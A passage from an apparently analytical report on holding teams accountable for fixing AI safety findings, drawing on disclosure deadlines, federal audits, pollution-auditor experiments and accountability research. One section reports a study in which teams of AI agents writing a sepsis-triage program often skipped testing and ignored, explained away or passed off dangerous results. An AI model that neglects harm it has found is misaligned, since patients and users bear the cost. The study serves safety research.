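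Developers also seem to have become faster at fixing flaws within the deadline. According to Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google*, they took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Google Project Zero also mentions one developer whose response became 40% faster over seven years. The main confounder is that the whole software industry was getting better at releasing updates, and no similar set of flaws was reported to the same companies without a deadline for comparison. Publication is a plausible cause of the improvement, but we can't tell from these figures how much would have happened anyway.

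#### Google's own late repairs

Five of the six overdue flaws in the 2026 list are in Google's Pixel phones or its Android software. The sixth, at Samsung, was two days late when Google last updated the list. Across all products, Google had fixed four of its ten flaws within 90 days, while other developers had fixed 33 of their 36. In Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, most repairs also came within 90 days, but Google took about 200 days to fix each of three flaws in a component called BigWave.

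Ten reports are too few to judge Google, and flaws in its phones may be harder to fix or depend on chip makers for repairs. Its developers fixed three flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, in 12 to 58 days. Still, Google's cases are the most like an AI company's, because the testers and the people who must make the repair have the same employer. A shared employer evidently doesn't guarantee a quick repair, even with a public deadline. Google Project Zero says it sends reports to Google's product teams through the same procedure that an outsider would use.

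#### Do deadlines reward shallow fixes?

A developer with ten days left can block the one attack the researchers demonstrated and leave the underlying mistake in place. In the table above, that would count as a fix. Google Project Zero acknowledges that several first repairs were incomplete or created new flaws. It offers to check repairs before release and often suggests a repair itself.

The team has changed its rules partly for this reason. Before 2020, Project Zero could publish details as soon as a repair came out, so a developer who finished early might leave its users less time to install it. In 2020 the team began a trial in which it kept details private for the full 90 days even if the repair came early. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that the aims were more thorough repairs and wider installation. The present rule, which keeps details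 private for 30 days after the repair, dates from 2021. On-time repairs were already common before either change, with a rate of 97.7% at the start of 2020 according to Security Magazine (2020).

None of these figures includes the share of repairs that later failed, so the objection stands. The objection would probably matter more for AI models, because engineers can overfit a model to the reported conversations. A deadline for AI findings would therefore need a retest on new conversations.

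Developers may also meet one researcher's deadline by neglecting another's report. Google Project Zero understands that some companies have put its reports ahead of those without deadlines. It hopes that more researchers will set deadlines, so that companies rank flaws by importance and hire enough people to fix them. Until then, some of the measured speed may come from neglecting reports that the measurements leave out.

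A developer also gains little by declaring a flaw unimportant. If it refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details and its own assessment of the refusal. The team reports that developers have become much better at judging its reports as a result. Inside an AI company, lowering a severity rating usually makes a finding less visible, so a similar rule would send every downgraded or rejected finding to someone more senior.

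#### Announcing the report before the repair

In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the developer, the product and the date the 90 days run out, but does not describe the flaw (Willis, 2025). Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, agreed to try the same policy. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change.

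Google Project Zero defends full publication by arguing that it usually publishes only one piece of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to complete the rest could have found another way in. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that anyone can copy. Publishing it on day 90 could do immediate harm. An early announcement without details would carry much less risk.

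An internal evaluation team usually has no right to publish anything. Its deadline will have similar force only if something else unwelcome happens when it expires, such as an automatic report to the board or a halt to the next release.

### Binding dates for flaws already under attack

Since November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that created the list, requires civilian federal agencies to repair each listed flaw by a set date, which by default is two weeks away for newer flaws. CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, so agencies don't have to debate how likely an attack is.

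The order was binding but set no penalty for missing a deadline. Agencies had to report their progress, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA still believes the list greatly sped up federal repairs, as SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative* reported when the list passed 1,000 flaws.

Independent research also found that organisations repaired listed flaws faster than unlisted ones, though not fast enough, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* (2024). That spring, Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, reported a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones.

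That comparison can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the attacks. A flaw that criminals are using gets into the news, and many companies would hurry to fix it even without CISA. Bitsight's other comparison is more useful because federal agencies and private companies can both read the list, but only the agencies are bound by its dates. The agencies were 56% more likely to meet them. Agencies also differ from companies in other ways, including their budgets and the help they get from CISA, so the dates may explain only part of the difference.

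On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive that combined this one with an older set of deadlines. It requires agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. Tenable, which sells vulnerability-scanning software, describes a table of 16 levels based on whether a system is exposed, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would do. Agencies must fix the worst flaws within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. CISA's reasons included the growing number of flaws that people find with AI, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

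An AI company could use the same approach for findings from real use. Evidence that users are already getting dangerous medical advice would trigger a short deadline, without another debate about whether simulated conversations are realistic. This approach wouldn't help with findings made before launch, when nobody outside the company could have been harmed yet.

### Auditors who can only recommend

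The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors warned about the funding of NASA's safety office in 1990, examines federal programmes for Congress but cannot compel agencies to change. Agencies had still carried out 78% of the recommendations it made five years earlier, against a target of 80%, according to the results for the 2026 financial year in GAO's *Performance*.

Through 2024, GAO measured the share of problems that agencies fixed within four years. This rate was between 75% and 77% from 2021 to 2023, then fell to 70% in 2024. In 2025 GAO lengthened the period to five years, and the rate rose to 77%. GAO explained that problems had become more complex and often involved several agencies, so fixing them took longer. That may well be true, but the rise is not evidence that agencies improved, because they had an extra year.

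#### How GAO follows up

GAO's staff check on each open recommendation at least once a year and post its status in a public database. They meet agency officials to find out what is causing delays. Before claiming that a recommendation produced a benefit, they document what the agency changed and how GAO's work led to it.

GAO writes to agency heads about the open recommendations it considers most important. In the 2025 financial year it sent 31 such letters, and for the first time it also wrote to the chief financial and information officers at some agencies, who are closer to the work of fixing the problems and may control the money for it. GAO's influence also depends on Congress, which funds the agencies and can ask an official in public why a recommendation is still open. An evaluation team that publishes a similar list inside its company would need its board or chief executive to read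 it.

#### Why the rate can flatter

Each recommendation counts once in the measured rate, however much it matters. In 2020 GAO advised the federal disaster agency to add fraud-reporting instructions to a guide, and the agency published the new guide in January 2025. In 2019 GAO advised the Department of Energy to change how it cleans up radioactive waste, a reform that GAO expects to save about $5 billion. Both count as successes, though they required very different amounts of work.

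Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 recommendations are easy, and that agencies carry out 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The overall rate would be 78%, the same as GAO's, although most of the hard problems would remain. GAO also writes the recommendations on which it is judged, so it has some incentive to ask for things that agencies are willing to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century* mentions a related complaint, that GAO's reports are overly cautious. The foundation is a think tank that wants GAO to be more aggressive.

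NASA's record gives some support to this concern. Legis1 reports that NASA made no progress in a year on four priority recommendations from GAO, which covered cybersecurity, contracting and the cost of the Artemis moon programme. Four items at one agency are a small sample, and GAO gives priority status only to open recommendations, so the list leaves out any that were carried out quickly.

The four-year rate can also miss late fixes. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for student loan call centres, but the Department of Education did not introduce them until October 2024, long after the four-year period had ended. A longer window counts more of these fixes but takes longer to show that an agency has stopped trying.

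In 2024 Congress ordered GAO to test setting timeframes for new recommendations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO During Its Leadership Transition*. If GAO set timeframes for some recommendations but not for similar ones, the results could be better evidence on the effect of deadlines than anything from Project Zero.

#### What happened when GAO hid its name

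GAO auditors recently wrote to 23 agencies, as ordinary members of the public rather than as auditors, about websites and forms that people with disabilities could not use properly. FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026) reports that 14 agencies had fixed the problem by May 2026 and nine had not. Nineteen agencies never replied, so at least ten must have fixed the problem without telling the person who reported it.

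GAO warned that the results may not represent how each agency handles complaints, but they suggest that agencies will often make a small repair for someone with no rank. Counting replies would also understate the fix rate, because agencies made some repairs without replying. An evaluator who relied on replies would have found at most four of the 14 repairs, and GAO's staff could find them all only by testing the pages again.

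### Risk officers with more standing

GAO's influence comes partly from access to people at the top. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether similar standing made a difference inside American banks. They built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 large, publicly traded bank groups from 1995 to 2010.

Much of the index measured the rank of the chief risk officer, the executive who monitors and limits the risks other managers take. A bank scored higher if it had such an officer, if the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. The index also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

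Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk from its share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had smaller losses on those days during the crisis, as well as fewer bad loans and better profits. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

Banks choose their own risk officers, which makes the effect of an officer's rank hard to measure. A cautious bank may hire a powerful officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer's rank reflects the bank's caution rather than causing it. But a bank planning to take large risks may also appoint a strong officer to manage them, which would hide some of the benefit.

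To reduce this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. This removes the effect of permanent differences in caution between banks and tests whether a bank's risk fell after it strengthened its risk management. They used the previous year's index so that the change in standing came before the result. They also used a statistical method that allows for the effect of past risk on a bank's present choices, since a bank that has just lost money might promote its risk officer.

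These steps make a causal effect more believable, but they can't rule out a change in the bank's attitude to risk as the explanation. A new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the risk officer and sell the worst loans in the same year. The index also combines the officer's rank with the quality of the board committee, so a company can't use it to decide which to change first.

Rank could matter more or less at an AI company than at a bank. A bank's risk officer can often control risk directly by limiting how much a trader may lose, and the limit applies every day. A head of safety evaluation may become involved only at launch. Higher pay and a better title would help that person get a meeting with the chief executive, but the study gives little reason to expect the same benefit as at banks if the person still can't change the release.

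### More findings than repairs

Rank and deadlines help only if somebody has time to make the repair. In 2026, AI made that less likely in computer security. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its models have found. In a critical review of the ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November.

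So only about 4% of those 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. This figure mixes reports of different ages, so it isn't comparable to GAO's fix rate. If Anthropic had sent most of the reports in the previous few weeks, even diligent maintainers would have fixed few of the flaws. Some maintainers may also have made repairs that the ledger didn't yet show, as the silent agencies did. A fair rate would be the share of all flaws Anthropic reported in one month that had a working repair 90 days later.

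The difference is still large enough to suggest a backlog. Finding a flaw now takes much less human work, but a maintainer still has to understand the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and release it. Volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software in their spare time.

Suppose maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month and evaluators start to report 500. The fix rate falls from 100% to 20% at best, although the maintainers are working as hard as ever. A 90-day deadline wouldn't help, because about 1,500 reports would arrive in that time and maintainers could fix only 300 of them. Ranking the reports would help. If 100 of the 500 monthly flaws are dangerous, maintainers who work in no particular order will fix about 20 of those a month, but they could fix all 100 if the reports were sorted to put dangerous flaws first.

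CISA's new directive does this sorting for federal agencies. The need for it may be growing. According to Tenable's summary of Verizon's 2026 report, organisations fully repaired a smaller share of flaws in 2025 than in 2024, when they repaired 38%.

Large companies can also receive many reports at once. Google Project Zero sent Apple 14 reports on 25 August 2026, and Apple had fixed four of them by 3 November. On that date, Apple had 33 open reports from Project Zero, none yet overdue. Many concerned the code that opens image files, so one deeper repair might remove several flaws.

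AI evaluation teams are likely to have the same problem. An automated red team can produce thousands of bad conversations overnight, and a product team that receives them as separate findings will probably ignore most of them, as Facebook's developers ignored the nightly list. Grouping the conversations by likely cause would produce fewer, more useful findings. A company that doubles its testing budget will probably also need more engineers for repairs, or its fix rate will fall as better testing finds more problems.

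### The figures AI companies would have to publish

An AI company that wants outsiders to judge how it handles findings could publish a few numbers each quarter. It would need to track every finding from the date an evaluator filed it, because a count of closed tickets leaves out findings that nobody worked on.

| Figure | What readers could learn from it | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings filed in the quarter | How many findings the other figures should account for | Project Zero's public list |
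| Share fixed and retested after 30, 90 and 365 days | How fast the company makes repairs, and whether the slow ones ever arrive | GAO's rate, which uses a single period |
| Findings closed by risk acceptance, a lower rating or rejection | How often paperwork replaced a repair | Project Zero's published refusals |
| Fixes that failed a retest or stopped working later | Whether deadlines are producing shallow repairs | No regular count at Project Zero, CISA or GAO |
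| Number and age of open findings | Whether evaluators are finding faults faster than engineers can repair them | Project Zero's table of overdue flaws |

A company's reported fix rate would depend heavily on its definitions. Suppose evaluators file 200 serious findings in a quarter. A year later, engineers have fixed and retested 150 of them, including 120 within 90 days. Managers have accepted the risk of 20 and lowered the rating of 10, and the other 20 remain open. The company could truthfully report that it fixed 60% within 90 days, or 75% within a year. It could also leave out the accepted and downgraded findings and report 88%, or count them as "closed" and report 90%. Readers would need the full set of numbers to compare it with another company.

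Even then, a higher rate would not necessarily mean a safer company, because the evaluators may have looked only for easy faults. Readers would also need to know what the evaluators tested and how many hours they spent on it. If a company rewarded managers for the published rate, evaluators would face pressure to file minor findings and leave out the difficult ones. An outside assessor could check for this by comparing a sample of test results with the findings the team filed.

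Existing disclosures don't supply these figures. State laws require incident reports only after something has gone wrong, and an error budget measures how often a system fails, not how long engineers have known about a particular fault. Companies may reasonably refuse to describe unrepaired jailbreaks, but they could follow Project Zero's 2025 trial and publish only the product, the filing date and the deadline, perhaps with a severity rating. Readers could then see, for example, that a serious finding about a chatbot had been open for 200 days, without learning how to exploit it.

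## Controlled experiments on accountability and auditing

Randomly assigning auditors, deadlines or responsibilities can rule out most of the alternative explanations that complicate comparisons between banks or software companies. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on an AI company's evaluation and product teams, but economists have run them on pollution auditors, psychologists on people who had to justify their decisions, and computer scientists on teams of AI agents.

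### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures what the factory releases into water and air, and reports to the state regulator. Traditionally the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (then around $480), less than sampling and laboratory analysis usually cost, so some auditors were evidently reporting numbers they had never measured. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely read them. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

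Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to reform this system for a random half of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each factory in that half an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

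Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories kept boiler dust within the legal limit, with most readings just below it. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of factories were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. At the reformed factories, the figure was about 5%, roughly 80% lower. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the reformed factories, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

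In response, the factories cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, obscures this difference by giving a combined 28% cut in air and water pollutants. The average fall also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

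Although pollution fell, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and they made almost all of the reductions. A product team may likewise fix only the faults that somebody would punish it for.

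Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the extra money, and one who faced checks but still needed the factory's business would have reason to stay lenient. Gujarat has since extended the reforms to the whole state, and in 2015 it began using software to assign auditors at random.

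An AI company could copy most of this. Someone outside the product team would choose its evaluators and pay them, a second group would repeat one test in five, and evaluators would earn more when the two sets of results agreed. This bonus wouldn't encourage evaluators to report trivial findings, as a payment per finding would. It would work well for failure rates in simulated conversations, which another team can measure again, but less well for severity ratings, since two evaluators might agree only because both had learned which rating causes the least trouble.

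#### Twice as many inspections

While the audit reform was under way, the same economists ran a second experiment on the regulator's own inspections. They doubled the rate of inspection at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

The economists think the extra visits went to the wrong factories. Left to itself, the regulator sent inspectors where it expected serious pollution. Half the factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it thought dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, and in the economists' model an inspection chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one. The regulator's penalties probably made this worse. Random visits were more likely to find violations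 too small to punish, so factories could continue them even after an inspector had recorded them.

An AI company that doubled its number of randomly chosen test conversations might get a similarly small return. It would do better to let evaluators focus on the features they suspect and to ensure that serious findings carry some penalty for the product team. Some random testing is still useful, because evaluators can be wrong about which features are dangerous. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted, even though it targeted them fairly well.

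### Having to justify a decision

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to explain oneself to somebody. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the experiments, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that this expectation can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability helps most when people learn they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and when their audience is well informed, has views they don't know, and cares more about accuracy than about a particular answer.

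*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment in which participants gave their views on political questions, and some expected to justify those views to another person. Participants who knew that person's politics and hadn't yet stated a position tended to shift towards that person's opinion, which takes little effort. Those who didn't know the other person's views thought more flexibly and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already stated a position spent most of their effort defending it.

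People at work may be even keener to please. For *Do the Right Thing*, researchers asked staff from several advertising agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what would be acceptable to the people they answered to, and not always the most accurate information. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 1999 review, told Government Executive in 2017 that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

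A release meeting two weeks before a launch has nearly all the wrong conditions for accountability to work. Everyone knows what the senior person in the room wants to hear, and the product manager has already promised a date. Asking the manager for a better justification at that point may only produce a longer defence of the launch. Asking earlier would be more useful. For example, the product manager could write down an acceptable failure rate before the tests begin, knowing that a randomly chosen reviewer from another department will ask about it. The manager couldn't tailor the answer to an unknown reviewer, and wouldn't yet have a test result to explain away.

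### Judging the process or the outcome

A company can judge its evaluators on how they work (process accountability) or on what happens afterwards (outcome accountability). Early experiments mostly favoured judging the process. In one, published by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw in 1992, students played managers who had to choose which of two beers would get extra marketing money. They then learned that their chosen beer had done badly, and had to divide more money between the two. Students who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the results. When only results count, only a recovery can vindicate someone whose choice is failing, so they have a reason to keep funding it.

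*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that favour process accountability but warns of blind spots in them. A ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants clarified one of these. Researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on their reasoning, their accuracy or both. Forecasters judged on accuracy made better predictions than those judged on reasoning, and the gap widened over time, but those judged on reasoning were better at sharing what they knew. Judging people on both produced more accurate forecasts than judging them on reasoning alone, and more useful sharing than judging them on accuracy alone.

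The difference may be in how much people could learn from their results. The students had one failing product to defend, while the forecasters answered many questions and regularly found out whether they were right. Evaluators can get similar feedback on common faults. If they predict that an assistant will refuse 9% of harmless health questions, the company can check within days of the launch. For a catastrophe that might happen once in twenty years, the company can check only whether the evaluators looked in the right places.

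#### Blaming evaluators for harm

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss the same choice for intelligence analysts, who also give warnings that somebody else must act on. They note the objection that it is unfair and demoralising to judge analysts on events they can't control, much as the controllability principle holds for managers. Judging them by outcomes can also mislead, because a warning looks mistaken if it prompts the government to act and the danger passes. The same problem arises when an AI evaluator reports a fault and engineers fix it, since nobody can tell from the outcome whether the fault would have caused harm. If a manager overrules the evaluator and somebody is hurt, a company that judges evaluators only by whether harm occurs would mark down the person who gave the correct warning.

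Pressure can also change what people report without making them better at spotting danger. Tetlock and Mellers explain this with a model in which dangerous and harmless cases give overlapping evidence, and analysts choose how much evidence they need before raising an alarm. Suppose evaluators examine 100 suspected faults, 20 of them dangerous. They flag 14 of the dangerous ones and 13 of the harmless ones. The company then starts punishing them for every harm they miss, so they flag anything even slightly suspicious. With the same skill, they might now flag 19 of the dangerous faults but also 40 of the harmless ones. The share of flagged faults that are dangerous falls from about half to about a third, which makes it easier for the product team to justify ignoring the list.

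Tetlock and Mellers report the concern that when analysts are judged only on process, the rules can turn into rituals and analysts work hard to look rigorous. Outcome measures can also be abused. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to keep the increases steady. A sensible compromise is to check evaluators' methods and also score the predictions they can reasonably make, such as a failure rate in the first month of use. Harm that follows an overruled warning would then count against the person who overruled it.

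### When several people could act

Three teams at the fictional company followed the chest-pain finding, but none fixed the problem. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure and asked for help. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice was cut off. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. The groups were small, with 13 students each in the first and last.

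Each person was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the victim might not have been much worse off. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, somebody would act about 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84), almost the same as the 85% for a single listener.

Later research has confirmed the effect but found limits to it. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled experiments with more than 7,700 participants in total and found that people helped less when others were present, but that the difference was smaller in dangerous emergencies. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues reported that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine in ten of the 219 public conflicts they studied on security-camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and that help was more likely when more people were present.

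The reassuring results from studies of dangerous emergencies may not apply to safety findings. Any bystander to a street fight can shout or call an ambulance, but usually only one or two teams have the tools to change a model. If the training team leaves a fault to others, it doesn't help that twenty other people are willing to act. There is also no cry for help with a safety finding, and people can dispute its severity rating.

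### Teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion of responsibility in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, which was impossible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, and no one else, would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

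Srinivasan and colleagues compared programs written by a single AI agent with programs written by a team, in which a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. All nine agents on the team ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Anthropic models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less.

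In a second task, the agents had to write a program that recommends news articles. Popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents again had to choose between two goals. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, so a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how safely a team of its copies would behave. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team across all five models.

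| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points (could be chance) | +4.3 points |
| Team with a written safety document | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points (could be chance) |
| Team with both the document and the lead | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |

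One of the eight coders was the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. On its own, this role worked well for the sepsis program with most models but did little for the news program. Results were most reliable when the project manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

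Two of the less successful arrangements are especially relevant to accountability without control. In one, every coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and for fixing any problem in it, whoever caused it. The coders had the tools to do this, but sharing the duty among eight agents worked less reliably than giving it to one. In the other, coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who could read the files but not edit them, much like an executive who hears about every finding but has to ask somebody else for each repair. The successful lead was solely responsible for safety and could make the changes directly.

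Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why teams did worse. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer dangerous results. When they did notice one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues found that 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents disappeared once they allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. For the news program, the same behaviour explained only 16% of the gap, and that could be chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but a doubtful one for the news result. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so the evidence for the 84% is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Another Claude model classified the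 transcripts, and it had information about how each run had ended.

#### From agents to people

These agents had no launch bonus, manager to fear or friends on the product team, yet many still didn't act on dangerous results. Dividing a job into parts can therefore be enough to create a safety gap, at least among agents trained to follow instructions closely. An evaluator's finding may stall even when each engineer is doing an assigned task well, so a stall doesn't prove that the engineers are careless or cynical.

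We can't infer from the study how large the effect is among people. Eight copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, while a human team may include someone stubborn who tests the whole product without being asked. People also remember the last accident and worry about their reputations, which could make them more careful or less willing to speak up. A human safety lead with permission to change anybody's work would probably meet resistance that the agents did not offer. The results apply most directly to companies that let teams of agents write software, and so far only to those using Anthropic's models.

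For human teams, the study is best treated as a source of ideas to test. Running an organisation a thousand times with different rules cost little, and no company could do that with its staff.

### The missing experiment

Conditions inside an AI company differ in important ways from those in all of these experiments. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of these factories in the year before the reform, whereas AI evaluators usually report to the company that wants to launch. Students in a laboratory justify themselves to strangers for an hour, but an evaluator may need the same engineer's goodwill for years. The AI agents' safety lead could repair a program on the spot, while retraining a large model may take weeks. Facebook's comparison of nightly warnings with comments during code review was closer to a product team's daily work,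 but Facebook didn't assign the warnings at random.

A large AI company could run the missing experiment with the findings its evaluators already file. A computer would randomly split the findings in two, give each finding in one half a single named owner with authority to order the change, and send the rest through the usual process. A second random draw would give half of all the findings a 30-day deadline. After 90 days, evaluators who didn't know which treatment each finding had received would retest each fault with new conversations. The main result would be the share of faults that engineers had actually repaired, regardless of whether the tickets were marked as fixed.

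If engineers normally repair half of findings within 90 days, an experiment with about 170 findings in each group would usually be large enough to detect a rise to 65%. The company could use the same 340 findings to test both owners and deadlines. It should exclude findings about problems that might kill someone and handle those as fast as it can.

As with Project Zero's deadlines, engineers might repair these findings on time by neglecting others, and the deadlines would look effective even if total repairs stayed the same. To check for this, the company could assign deadlines to whole product teams instead of single findings. With twenty teams, it could give ten deadlines for six months, then swap the groups for another six, counting every repair throughout.
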